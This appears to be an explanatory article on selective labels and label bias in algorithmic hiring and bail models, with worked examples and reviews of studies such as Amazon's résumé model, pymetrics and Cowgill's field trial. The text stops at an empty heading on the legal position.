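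*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. Doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients they suspect of having a disease, so they cannot easily tell how accurate a cheaper test would be for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on this problem back to 1983.

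### Three models from the same decisions

Suppose two identical groups, A and B, each send a company 100 applicants. Half of each group would succeed in the job with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, so the average is 0.7. Managers can tell the stronger half from the weaker half in an interview, but nobody records what they notice. They hire everyone in group A and only the stronger half of group B.

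The data contain nothing useful about the applicants except their group, so a model has to give everyone in a group the same score. That score depends on what the developer trains the model to predict.

| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether managers hired the person | All applicants | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Whether the person succeeded | Only those hired | 0.7 | 0.9 |
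| Whether the person was hired and succeeded | All applicants | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| True chance of success | | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A model that predicts hiring copies the managers' preference for group A. This is an example of bias inheritance, where the more biased the people who produced the data were against a group, the worse the model treats that group.

A model that predicts success among those hired does the opposite. Everyone hired from group B came from its stronger half, so 90 per cent of them succeeded, and the model gives all of group B a score of 0.9. If the managers had treated the groups alike, the model would have given both groups 0.7. This is bias reversal, in which a model treats a group better the more biased people were against it.

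Developers sometimes fill the gaps in the outcome column with zeros, which counts everyone the managers turned away as a failure. Managers hired half of group B, and 90 per cent of those people succeeded, so the model's score for group B is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The model inherits the bias again, even though the developer set out to predict success.

Bias reversal helps group B, but it is still an error. If the company hired everyone with a score above 0.8, it would hire all of group B and nobody from group A, although the groups are identical. Only 70 per cent of the new employees would succeed, instead of the 90 per cent the model predicted.

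### The general result

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that the same pattern holds for a wide range of cases. They mostly discuss police officers deciding whom to search, but they extend the argument to hiring. In the hiring version, a manager knows an applicant's recorded features X, their group, and some unrecorded information U. The manager uses all of it to estimate the applicant's productivity and hires when

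estimated productivity ≥ c for group A

estimated productivity ≥ c + τ for group B

Here c is the ordinary hiring threshold, and τ is the extra productivity the manager demands from group B, so a more biased manager has a larger τ. This is taste-based discrimination, because the manager's estimates are accurate but the thresholds differ by group.

Their first theorem concerns a model that predicts productivity from the records of people who were hired. Among group B applicants with the same recorded features, each one's estimated productivity is the average for these applicants plus an amount that depends on U and can be negative. The manager hires those for whom this amount is above a cutoff. When τ rises, the cutoff rises, and the average of the amounts above it cannot fall. The average estimated productivity of those hired therefore rises or stays the same. The model has no access to U,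 so it predicts productivity from group and recorded features alone. Its predictions for group B therefore also rise or stay the same, while its predictions for group A do not change.

The second theorem concerns a model that predicts the hiring decision for all applicants. When τ rises, managers stop hiring applicants in group B whose estimated productivity lies between the old threshold and the new one, and they hire nobody new from the group. The share of group B that managers hire therefore falls or stays the same, and so does the model's score.

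The third theorem applies when unhired applicants are counted as failures, and its proof is almost the same. Some of the applicants who are no longer hired when τ rises would have succeeded. Their successes disappear from the data, so the share of group B recorded as both hired and successful cannot rise.

These theorems compare models trained on the decisions of more and less biased managers, so they do not show that a model will prefer group B to group A. For instance, if group B has weaker recorded qualifications, a model may still give it lower scores than group A, but a model trained on fair managers' decisions would have scored group B even lower.

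Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped over 4 million pedestrians between 2008 and 2013 and searched more than 350,000. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the unrecorded information. Then they deleted some of the searches to create data sets with different amounts of bias against Black pedestrians. As the bias increased, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, put more Black pedestrians in that half. The simulation shows that the theorems work with realistic features and limited data, but it cannot show how often real decisions meet the theorems' assumptions, because the researchers built those assumptions into it.

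### What reversal requires

Bias reversal depends on a fair measure of success. In the two-group example, suppose managers also recorded a quarter of group B's successes as failures. The recorded success rate of group B's hires would fall from 0.9 to 0.675, below group A's 0.7, and the model would favour group A. The reversal disappears once managers misrecord more than two-ninths of group B's successes. Ratings from supervisors and customers can contain this kind of bias, and in the French grocery chain biased managers lowered actual performance.

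Managers must also know something useful that is not in the data. If they hired half of group B at random, 70 per cent of those hires would succeed, and a model trained on them would correctly score both groups at 0.7. If the managers had some insight but made mistakes, so that 30 of their 50 hires from group B came from the stronger half, group B's score would be 0.74. Rambachan and Roth prove that, under certain conditions, random errors of judgement do not change the direction of their result, but such errors can make the reversal smaller. They also warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping or judging one group less accurately than another, may lead to different conclusions.

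Managers may know less about applicants than they think. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs and introduced a test that graded applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could overrule the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. A manager whose rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 or 7 per cent less time. If managers had overruled the test because of something they had learned about the applicants, those who did so most should have hired people who stayed longer.

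The company later hired some applicants whom managers had passed over, which allows a more direct comparison. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. For green applicants passed over for a yellow one, the difference was only 4 per cent and could be due to chance.

These results suggest that managers in such jobs have little useful private information, or that bias and mistakes outweigh it. A model trained on their hires should show little reversal if the managers lack such information, but it could still show some if they have it, because a manager can be both perceptive and prejudiced. The companies' records do not include job offers, so some managers who seemed to overrule the test may have been turned down by better applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also point out that a manager's judgement may be more useful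 in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Evidence from bail decisions

It is hard to measure how much selective labels distort a real model, because doing so requires outcomes for people who were not selected. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimated these outcomes for bail in New York City, where courts assigned judges to cases almost at random and some judges released more than 85 per cent of defendants. The researchers compared misconduct among defendants released by stricter and more lenient judges, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everybody to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released.

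They then examined a conventional model trained only on released defendants, using 12 features that did not include race. Among defendants equally likely to miss court or be arrested again, the model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants, a difference of about 8 per cent. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5 per cent but barely changed the racial gap.

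If the bias reversal had been large, correcting for it should have widened the gap. Judges who set a stricter standard for Black defendants would have released only unusually safe ones, and the conventional model would have underestimated the risk of the rest. Most of the gap instead came from features such as earlier felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same propensity for misconduct. Past bias in policing could produce this difference. A model's features can therefore put a group at a disadvantage even when the outcome measure is fair.

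### Adjusting a model on the wrong people

Selective labels can also mislead a developer who tries to make a model fair. Suppose the company in the two-group example starts recording the trait that separates stronger applicants from weaker ones. A model trained on its hires now gives the correct scores, 0.9 and 0.5, in both groups. Its training data include no weaker applicants from group B, but if the model ignores group membership, it can learn about them from group A. With a threshold of 0.8, it selects the stronger half of each group, which contains 45 of the 70 people who would succeed.

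The developer checks the model for equal opportunity, a standard that requires it to select the same share of capable people from each group, but has outcomes only for past hires. Among past hires who succeeded, the model selects 64 per cent of those in group A. It selects 100 per cent of those in group B, because managers hired only from that group's stronger half. The model therefore seems to favour group B, and to equalise the shares, the developer has it accept only 64 per cent of group B's stronger applicants, chosen at random. When the company applies the adjusted model to all applicants, it selects 64 per cent of the capable people in group A and 41 per cent of those in group B. Lowering the threshold for group A instead would also put group B at a disadvantage, because the model would select 100 per cent of the capable people in group A and 64 per cent of those in group B.

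Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that under fairly general conditions a model can remain unfair after developers adjust it for fairness, and that the remaining unfairness harms the group that previously faced harsher screening. They found this pattern in a simulated lending example and in the stop-and-frisk data. Rambachan and Roth studied models without a fairness adjustment, so the two results do not contradict each other.

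### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names and the group column does not stop a model from inheriting bias if proxies for group remain in the data. Suppose that 90 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A list a certain hobby, which has nothing to do with ability, and that a model is trained to predict hiring from the hobby but not the group. Of the 100 people who list the hobby, managers hired 45 of the 90 from group B and all 10 from group A, so the model scores people with the hobby at 0.55. It scores people without it at 0.95.

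Group A now averages 0.91 and group B averages 0.59. Deleting the column reduced the gap from 0.5 to 0.32 and moved some of the harm to the members of group A who share the hobby. Any cutoff between the model's two scores would reject 90 per cent of group B, whereas the managers rejected only half.

A résumé contains many weak clues like this one, and modern models can combine them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much such clues reveal about gender in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted each applicant's résumé, essays, transcripts and reference letters into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A simple model could use these numbers to tell men from women with an AUC of 99.6 per cent. The AUC is the chance that the model, given one man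 and one woman, correctly tells which is which, so guessing would score 50 per cent. After they removed names and replaced pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones, the AUC was still 81.2 per cent.

To see what this does to predictions, the researchers added an artificial bias to the scores that admissions staff had given, which ran from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the result without a gender column. Then they rewrote each application to make the applicant seem male or female, and compared the model's predictions. They showed that

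bias of the model = bias without the added label bias + 2b × 0.912

The value 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the applicant's apparent gender in the embeddings. If the embeddings had contained no information about gender, the value would have been 0 and the model would not have learned the added bias. With b at 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell almost to zero.

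Even without the added bias, the model favoured women by 0.67 points, although the staff's own decisions showed virtually no bias once the researchers accounted for more information. The embeddings had missed some gender-related things that mattered to the staff, so the model used gender as a substitute for them. A model that penalises signs of gender is therefore not proof that the people whose decisions it learned from were biased.

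Proxies can also transmit a reversal. If the model in the hobby example is trained to predict success among past hires, it predicts 0.86 for people who list the hobby and 0.71 for everyone else. However, Rambachan and Roth show that when the features reveal group membership only imperfectly, more bias in the decisions can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

Isley and colleagues recommend choosing useful features instead of trying to remove harmful ones. They and the admissions staff drew up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation, and had a language model score every application on them. A model trained on these scores showed almost no bias when the researchers changed an applicant's apparent gender. It also selected more women and better applicants than the alternatives they tested. Some bias can remain because biased labels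 can still distort the weight the model gives each measure. For example, if women more often have experience in public service, a model trained on labels biased against women may undervalue that experience.

### Why the test results look good

Because the test labels come from the same managers, a biased model can look far more accurate than a fair one. Suppose again that the company records which applicants belong to the stronger half. One model copies the managers exactly, selecting everyone in group A and the stronger half of group B. Another selects the stronger half of each group. Tested against the managers' decisions, the first model is 100 per cent accurate and the second only 75 per cent, because the second rejects 50 people from group A whom the managers hired. If the company could see who would really succeed, it would find both models correct for 70 per cent of applicants, so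 the first model's 25-point lead comes entirely from repeating the managers' bias.

The admissions experiment had the same problem. The models that used embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the model limited to the 396 measures, but predicted the original scores less accurately. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when labels are biased, adding a feature can make a model's predictions of the true outcome worse. The feature may improve predictions of the biased label by helping the model reproduce the bias, so developers are wrong to assume, as they often do, that extra features can only help because a model can ignore useless ones.

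Few data sets contain both a biased label and a better one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one that does, with people's guesses about how well each of 856 school students would do and the students' actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses and applied various methods for making the predictions fairer. The fairer models were less accurate when tested against more guesses, which is the trade-off developers usually report, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods that looked best in the first test tended to do worse in the second. This is only one small data set, and the actual results may contain some bias of their own, but it shows that fairer models can appear less accurate because of the labels used to test them.

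Selective labels cause a different problem. The model that scored group B at 0.9 would pass a test on past hires, because 90 per cent of group B's hires did succeed. Its error appears only when the company starts hiring people whom its managers would have rejected. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for cases where the evaluation data come from the decision system that the developer hopes to improve.

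### Reweighting the labels

If better labels are unavailable, a developer can try to correct for the bias in the existing ones. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) proposes doing this by weighting some training examples more than others, without changing any labels.

Suppose recruiters interviewed 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, and the developer believes that a fair process would have interviewed both groups at the same rate. The odds of an interview are 50/50, or 1, for group A, and 20/80, or 0.25, for group B. The developer therefore needs each interview in group B to count four times as much as each rejection. Under Jiang and Nachum's formula, the weights are:

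weight of a positive row = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of a negative row = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

Setting λ to ln 4, or about 1.39, for group B gives its positive rows a weight of 0.8 and its negative rows a weight of 0.2. The 20 interviews and the 80 rejections then each have a total weight of 16, so the model learns an interview rate of 50 per cent for group B. For group A, λ is 0 and every row has a weight of 0.5.

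With many features, λ is harder to work out, so the method starts with λ at 0, trains a model and compares each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. If a group's rate is too low, the method raises that group's λ, recalculates the weights and retrains the model, repeating until the rates match.

Jiang and Nachum proved that training on the weighted rows is equivalent to training on the true labels if two assumptions hold. One is that the true labels meet the developer's chosen fairness standard. In the example, this means the groups must really deserve interviews at the same rate. If they do not, the weights introduce an error instead of removing one.

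The other assumption is that the recruiters tried to be accurate and departed from the truth as little as their overall bias allowed. In the example, this means the bias divided the odds of an interview by four for everyone in group B. A deserved chance of 90 per cent would have fallen to 69 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 20 per cent. The assumption fails if recruiters are prejudiced only against graduates of women's colleges. The weights would then help all women equally, giving too little help to those graduates and too much to other women.

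The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with known correct labels. They changed a random fifth of the training labels to "2", then adjusted the weights until the model predicted "2" a tenth of the time, its true frequency. The model classified 96.2 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with 88.2 per cent without the weights and 97.9 per cent when trained on the correct labels. The test favoured the method because the researchers knew the true rate and had spread the errors at random.

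They also tried the method on five standard data sets about people, where it often produced fairer models than the alternatives. In one, which records whether people earn more than $50,000, it cut the measured gap from 0.117 to 0.004 while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. But they calculated these error rates from the original labels, so the results cannot show whether the models came closer to the truth.

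Later research has found that training can correct for biased labels when the bias has a simple form. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a case in which the labels of some capable people in one group flip from positive to negative at random. Under certain conditions, either reweighting the data or requiring the model to satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data recovers the best possible model. Requiring equalised odds fails because this stricter standard also demands that the model wrongly select the same share of unsuitable people from each group. Some capable people in the disadvantaged group are labelled negative, so a perfect model appears to select too many unsuitable people from that group, and the standard rules it out. Requiring equal selection rates, without reweighting, also fails to recover the best model reliably.

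Favier and colleagues likewise found situations in which the model that scores best on a fairness measure is not the fairest one possible. A correction has to restore the right number of positive labels to a group and give them to the right people. In a related criticism, Isley and colleagues say that reweighting depends on strong assumptions about how the bias arose, and that these may not hold in practice.

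### Weights cannot replace missing people

Statisticians use a different kind of weight for selective labels. If managers hired one in four people with a certain record, each hire counts four times, to represent that person and the three the managers rejected. This works when the people hired resemble the people rejected with the same record. It fails in the two-group example because managers hired only the stronger half of group B. Each hire would count twice, but the model would still predict 0.9 because it would have no labels from the weaker half.

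The weights work only if everyone had some chance of selection. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that experts may agree so completely about certain people that they never select any of them. If no manager has ever hired someone without a degree, the data contain nobody without a degree whose weight the developer could increase. If the chance of selection is small but not zero, a few people carry very large weights and the results become unstable, as *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains.

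A developer can instead predict the missing outcomes and allow for errors in those predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tested such an algorithm in partly simulated environments, where it was about as fair and accurate as one with access to all the true outcomes. The algorithm's guarantees depend on how confident the developer can be in the predictions, which is hard to judge for people unlike anyone the company has hired. The other option is to collect the missing outcomes by making some hiring decisions partly at random, so that the company hires a few applicants it would normally reject and records their performance.

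## Hiring models trained on past decisions

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the models they use for hiring. The public learned of the best-known example, Amazon's résumé model, from a news report after the company had abandoned it. Researchers have studied a vendor's records, run a trial inside a company and tested new models on old applications. Some of these models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, while others led to more interviews for people whom recruiters tended to overlook.

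### Amazon's résumé model

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes software that a team at Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters report is based on accounts from five anonymous people who knew the project. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each of which recognised about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

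By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not rating men and women alike for technical jobs. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but could not rule out that other terms would have the same effect. The models also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

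Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The company never published the models, their training data or the size of the penalty.

It is unclear even what label the models were trained to predict. According to Dastin, the models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, biased recruiters may have caused the penalty. But if the developers trained the models to find people who resembled past applicants or employees, words typical of men would have gained weight simply because most of those people were men. The report shows that proxies for gender affected a real model, but not whether women fared worse with the software than with Amazon's recruiters.

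### Screening by computer game

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, analyses records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not veto the findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role as positive examples and those of random people from its database as negative examples. The model estimated whether an applicant played more like the employer's staff or like other players. It recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, on average 58 per cent of applicants.

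The games did not openly reveal race or sex, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The researchers checked the results with the four-fifths test of adverse impact. They also required a gap too large to put down to chance, measured by:

z = difference between the two groups' rates / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of all applicants in the two groups that the model recommended, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A gap counts as statistically significant when z is at least 1.96.

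### Why the pooled figures looked acceptable

With all the positions combined, every group passed the four-fifths test.

| Group | Share recommended | As a share of the white rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 97% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 91% |
| Black | 52.5% | 90% |

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and pooling can hide large gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

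| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 86% |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 63% |
| Both | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 116 of 200 (58%) | 91% |

The finance job fails the four-fifths test, and its z of 3.0 makes chance an unlikely explanation. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a z of about 1.3, which is too low to be statistically significant. The pooled rates, which are almost the same as the real ones for pymetrics, pass the four-fifths test.

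The researchers had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 136 failed. With so many tests, some positions would fail by chance, so they applied a stricter standard that keeps the expected share of false alarms below 5 per cent. Under that standard, 82 positions failed, or 10.6 per cent of those tested. These 82 positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants.

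By the same standard, 47 positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants, 17 on women, 4 on white applicants and 1 on men. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to test. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the positions with adverse impact.

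### A disparity without a known cause

The study measures disparities between groups but does not trace them to biased hiring, and the researchers had no evidence about whether employers had discriminated when hiring the employees used as positive examples. If an employer had hired few Black workers, its model would learn mostly from games played by people of other races, and any difference in how the groups played could count against Black applicants. But the groups applying for a job might also differ in age, education or country, which could affect how they played.

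The choice of negative examples could cause problems even without past discrimination. Comparing employees with random players rewards any trait the employees share, such as the bank traders' history of playing lacrosse, whether or not it helps them do the job. The researchers also had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. To link the disparities to past bias, they would need to compare models trained on staff from employers known to discriminate to different degrees.

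Stanford HAI's claim that the tools "increase racial bias" goes further than this evidence allows. No human screeners judged the same applicants, so the study cannot show whether the employers would have treated Black applicants better without the software. The researchers note that in the large correspondence experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of positions. That figure is not directly comparable with 10.6 per cent, because the experiment's invented applicants were equally qualified and the pymetrics applicants may not have been.

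### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, the same people may be rejected repeatedly. The vendor pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the average rate, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. The researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each position's actual rejection rate.

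They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

In Kline and colleagues' data, by contrast, employers' rejections looked independent. The researchers suggest that relying on one vendor may explain the repeated rejections. This comparison has a weakness, because the résumés in that experiment were equally appealing by design. Recruiters who agreed on which applicants were weak would also reject the same people repeatedly.

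### How inconsistent recruiters can help

Unlike the pymetrics study, work by Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, compared hiring software with human recruiters, both in theory and in a trial. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that a model can unlearn recruiters' bias if the recruiters are inconsistent enough. A biased recruiter in an unusually good mood may interview someone they would normally reject. If that person does well, the data will contain evidence against the bias.

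The version of the model in Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, has a recruiter choosing one of two candidates to interview. Suppose the stronger candidate would pass the interview with probability 0.6 and the weaker one with probability 0.3. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker candidate, but random influences such as the weather sometimes change the choice, so the recruiter picks the stronger candidate with probability q. The data record a 1 for a candidate who gets an interview and passes it, and a 0 for everyone else. An algorithm trained on many such decisions will learn these scores:

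score of the stronger candidate = q × 0.6

score of the weaker candidate = (1 − q) × 0.3

| Recruiter picks the stronger candidate | Score of the stronger | Score of the weaker | Recruiter's pass rate | Algorithm's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | 42% | 60% |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | 36% | 30% |

In the first row, the algorithm always picks the stronger candidate and does much better than the recruiter. In the second, it always picks the weaker one and does worse, because it no longer makes the recruiter's occasional lucky choice of the stronger one. The algorithm switches between the two at q = 1/3. If the candidates' chances were 0.9 and 0.1, it would switch when the recruiter picked the stronger candidate only a tenth of the time, because the difference in outcomes would be larger each time the recruiter made an exception.

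The algorithm still inherits some bias in the first row. It scores the stronger candidate only a third higher than the weaker one, although she is twice as likely to pass. But it makes the right choice every time, while the recruiter makes it 40 per cent of the time.

The argument depends on the exceptions being random, on recruiters knowing nothing useful that is missing from the data, and on how fairly the interviewers judge. If the interviewers' bias cuts the stronger candidate's recorded chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.3, the data would not favour her even if the recruiter chose by tossing a coin.

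The most consistent recruiters may provide developers with the least useful data, even though a model trained on their decisions will look very accurate.

### A trial with software engineers

Cowgill tested a model at a large company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company trained it on several hundred thousand past applications, using the text of the résumés but not names or demographic data. The label was whether the applicant had received a job offer, so applicants who never got an interview counted as failures.

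The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 who had at least a 10 per cent estimated chance of an offer. A computer randomly selected half of these for an automatic interview. Recruiters decided whether to interview the rest, as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Recruiters chose about half of the flagged candidates without help, and the automatic interviews raised the share by another 30 percentage points. To find out how these extra candidates did, Cowgill compared the two halves:

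success rate of extra candidates = difference in offer rates / difference in interview rates

The answer was 37 per cent, which means about 11 more offers for every 100 flagged candidates. The extra candidates were 14 per cent more likely to get an offer than those both the recruiters and the algorithm would have chosen, and 18 per cent more likely to accept one. After joining, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, though productivity was measured in lines of code added or deleted, which is a weak indicator of quality.

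The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and people without referrals, elite degrees or previous experience. The gains in productivity also came from these candidates. Recruiters who prefer referred applicants may therefore overlook good candidates, and a model trained on their decisions can find some of the people they miss.

Cowgill attributes the gains to candidates whom recruiters had usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The 2020 draft gives no figures for this explanation or for the separate groups, so the evidence for both is weaker than for the overall result. The trial also added interviews without taking any away, whereas a company with a fixed number of interviews would have to drop someone for each new candidate.

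The model's weights did not reliably show which applicants it helped. A model may penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalise it more. Cowgill found that the weight on a trait and the model's effect on applicants with that trait often had opposite signs. For the same reason, the penalty Amazon's model gave the word "women's" does not by itself show that women would have done better with Amazon's recruiters.

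### Interviewing people to learn about them

Cowgill's algorithm relied on accidental exceptions in old data. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) proposed that companies make exceptions on purpose. The study used 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large US company. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés, and the company hired about 10 per cent of the people it interviewed.

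The team trained a standard model on applicants who had been through an interview, with a label showing whether the company had hired them. It then built a second model that also favours applicants about whom it is uncertain. The 2024 working paper gives the scoring rule:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants with unusual features of which the model has seen few examples. With a single feature, it would be:

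bonus = distance of the applicant from the average / √(sum of squared distances from the average in the training data)

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in the training data have a music degree. The average of this yes-or-no feature is 0.05, and the sum of squared distances from that average is 47.5. An applicant with a music degree then gets a bonus of 0.95/√47.5, or 0.14, while everyone else gets less than 0.01. If the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of being hired for applicants with a music degree and 20 per cent for others, their scores are 0.37 and 0.21, so the applicant with the music degree gets the interview.

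Each interview adds a result to the training data. If the predictions had not changed by the time the data contained 10,000 people, 500 of them with music degrees, the scores would be about 0.19 and 0.20, and the model would stop favouring musicians. If musicians had done better than expected, their predicted chance would have risen and they would no longer need a large bonus.

The researchers ran both models on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, choosing as many people for interview as the recruiters had. They updated the models after every 100 applicants.

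| Who chose the interviews | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose more women and far more people whom the company would hire. But the standard model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. However, the exploring model's hiring yield was five points lower than the standard model's.

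Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of applicants in this period. If all the openings counted as one job, their interview rate would have been about 70 per cent of everyone else's under the recruiters and 30 per cent under the standard model. Both would have failed the four-fifths test. Under the exploring model, their rate would have been more than twice everyone else's, so the adverse impact would have been on the other applicants.

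The main models used race and sex as inputs. Without these inputs, the exploring model's Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' share, and its hiring yield fell slightly.

### Estimating how people would have done

Many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed, so the yields of 32 and 27 per cent are estimates. The team used the usual weights for selective labels, which make each interviewed applicant also represent similar applicants whom recruiters had rejected. The estimated yield is the weighted share of hires among the interviewed applicants whom the model would also have chosen.

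This method fails if recruiters picked the best people for reasons that the data do not record. That seems unlikely here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more than the researchers did. The company also assigned applicants at random to strict and lenient recruiters. If recruiters could spot strengths missing from the data, the strict ones, who passed only their favourites, should have chosen better people, but their candidates were no more likely to be hired.

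The random assignment also provided evidence that did not depend on the weights. Some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the company more often hired those with high scores from either model. Applicants who scored high on the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those who scored high on the standard model were less likely.

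The study used old applications, so the exploring model could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed. In live use, it would get results for everyone it chose. The label also reflects the judgement of the company's interviewers, who may have been biased. Job performance would have been a useful check, but the training data included performance ratings for only 296 people. Both models tended to give better performers higher scores, but the link was weak.

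### Why the results differ

The studies trained their models to predict different things and compared them with different alternatives.

| Model | Positive training example | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | Current employee | Other groups applying for the same position |
| Cowgill's trial | Past applicant who got an offer | Candidates whom recruiters also chose |
| Both models in *Hiring as Exploration* | Interviewed applicant whom the company hired | Recruiters' choices from the same applicants |

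The results seem to contradict the theorems of Rambachan and Roth. Cowgill labeled applicants who weren't interviewed as failures, which should lead to bias inheritance, yet the model helped groups that recruiters overlooked. The standard model in *Hiring as Exploration* was trained only on interviewed applicants, which can produce bias reversal, yet it chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

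But the theorems compare a model trained on biased decisions with one trained on fairer decisions, while these studies compare a model with the recruiters. Cowgill's model could inherit some of the recruiters' bias and still make better choices than they did. Bias reversal also requires recruiters to know something useful that is missing from the data, and the test with strict and lenient recruiters showed no sign that they did. Even a reversal would not have guaranteed Black and Hispanic applicants as many interviews as the recruiters gave them.

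A model's effect on candidates also depends on whether the number of interviews is fixed. Cowgill's trial added interviews, so the algorithm could help overlooked candidates without rejecting anyone. In *Hiring as Exploration* the number was fixed, so each candidate a model added replaced another.

The pymetrics results are compatible with all of this. A model that has an adverse impact on Black applicants can treat them better or worse than the employer's recruiters would have, and only a comparison on the same applicants would show which.

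### The legal position

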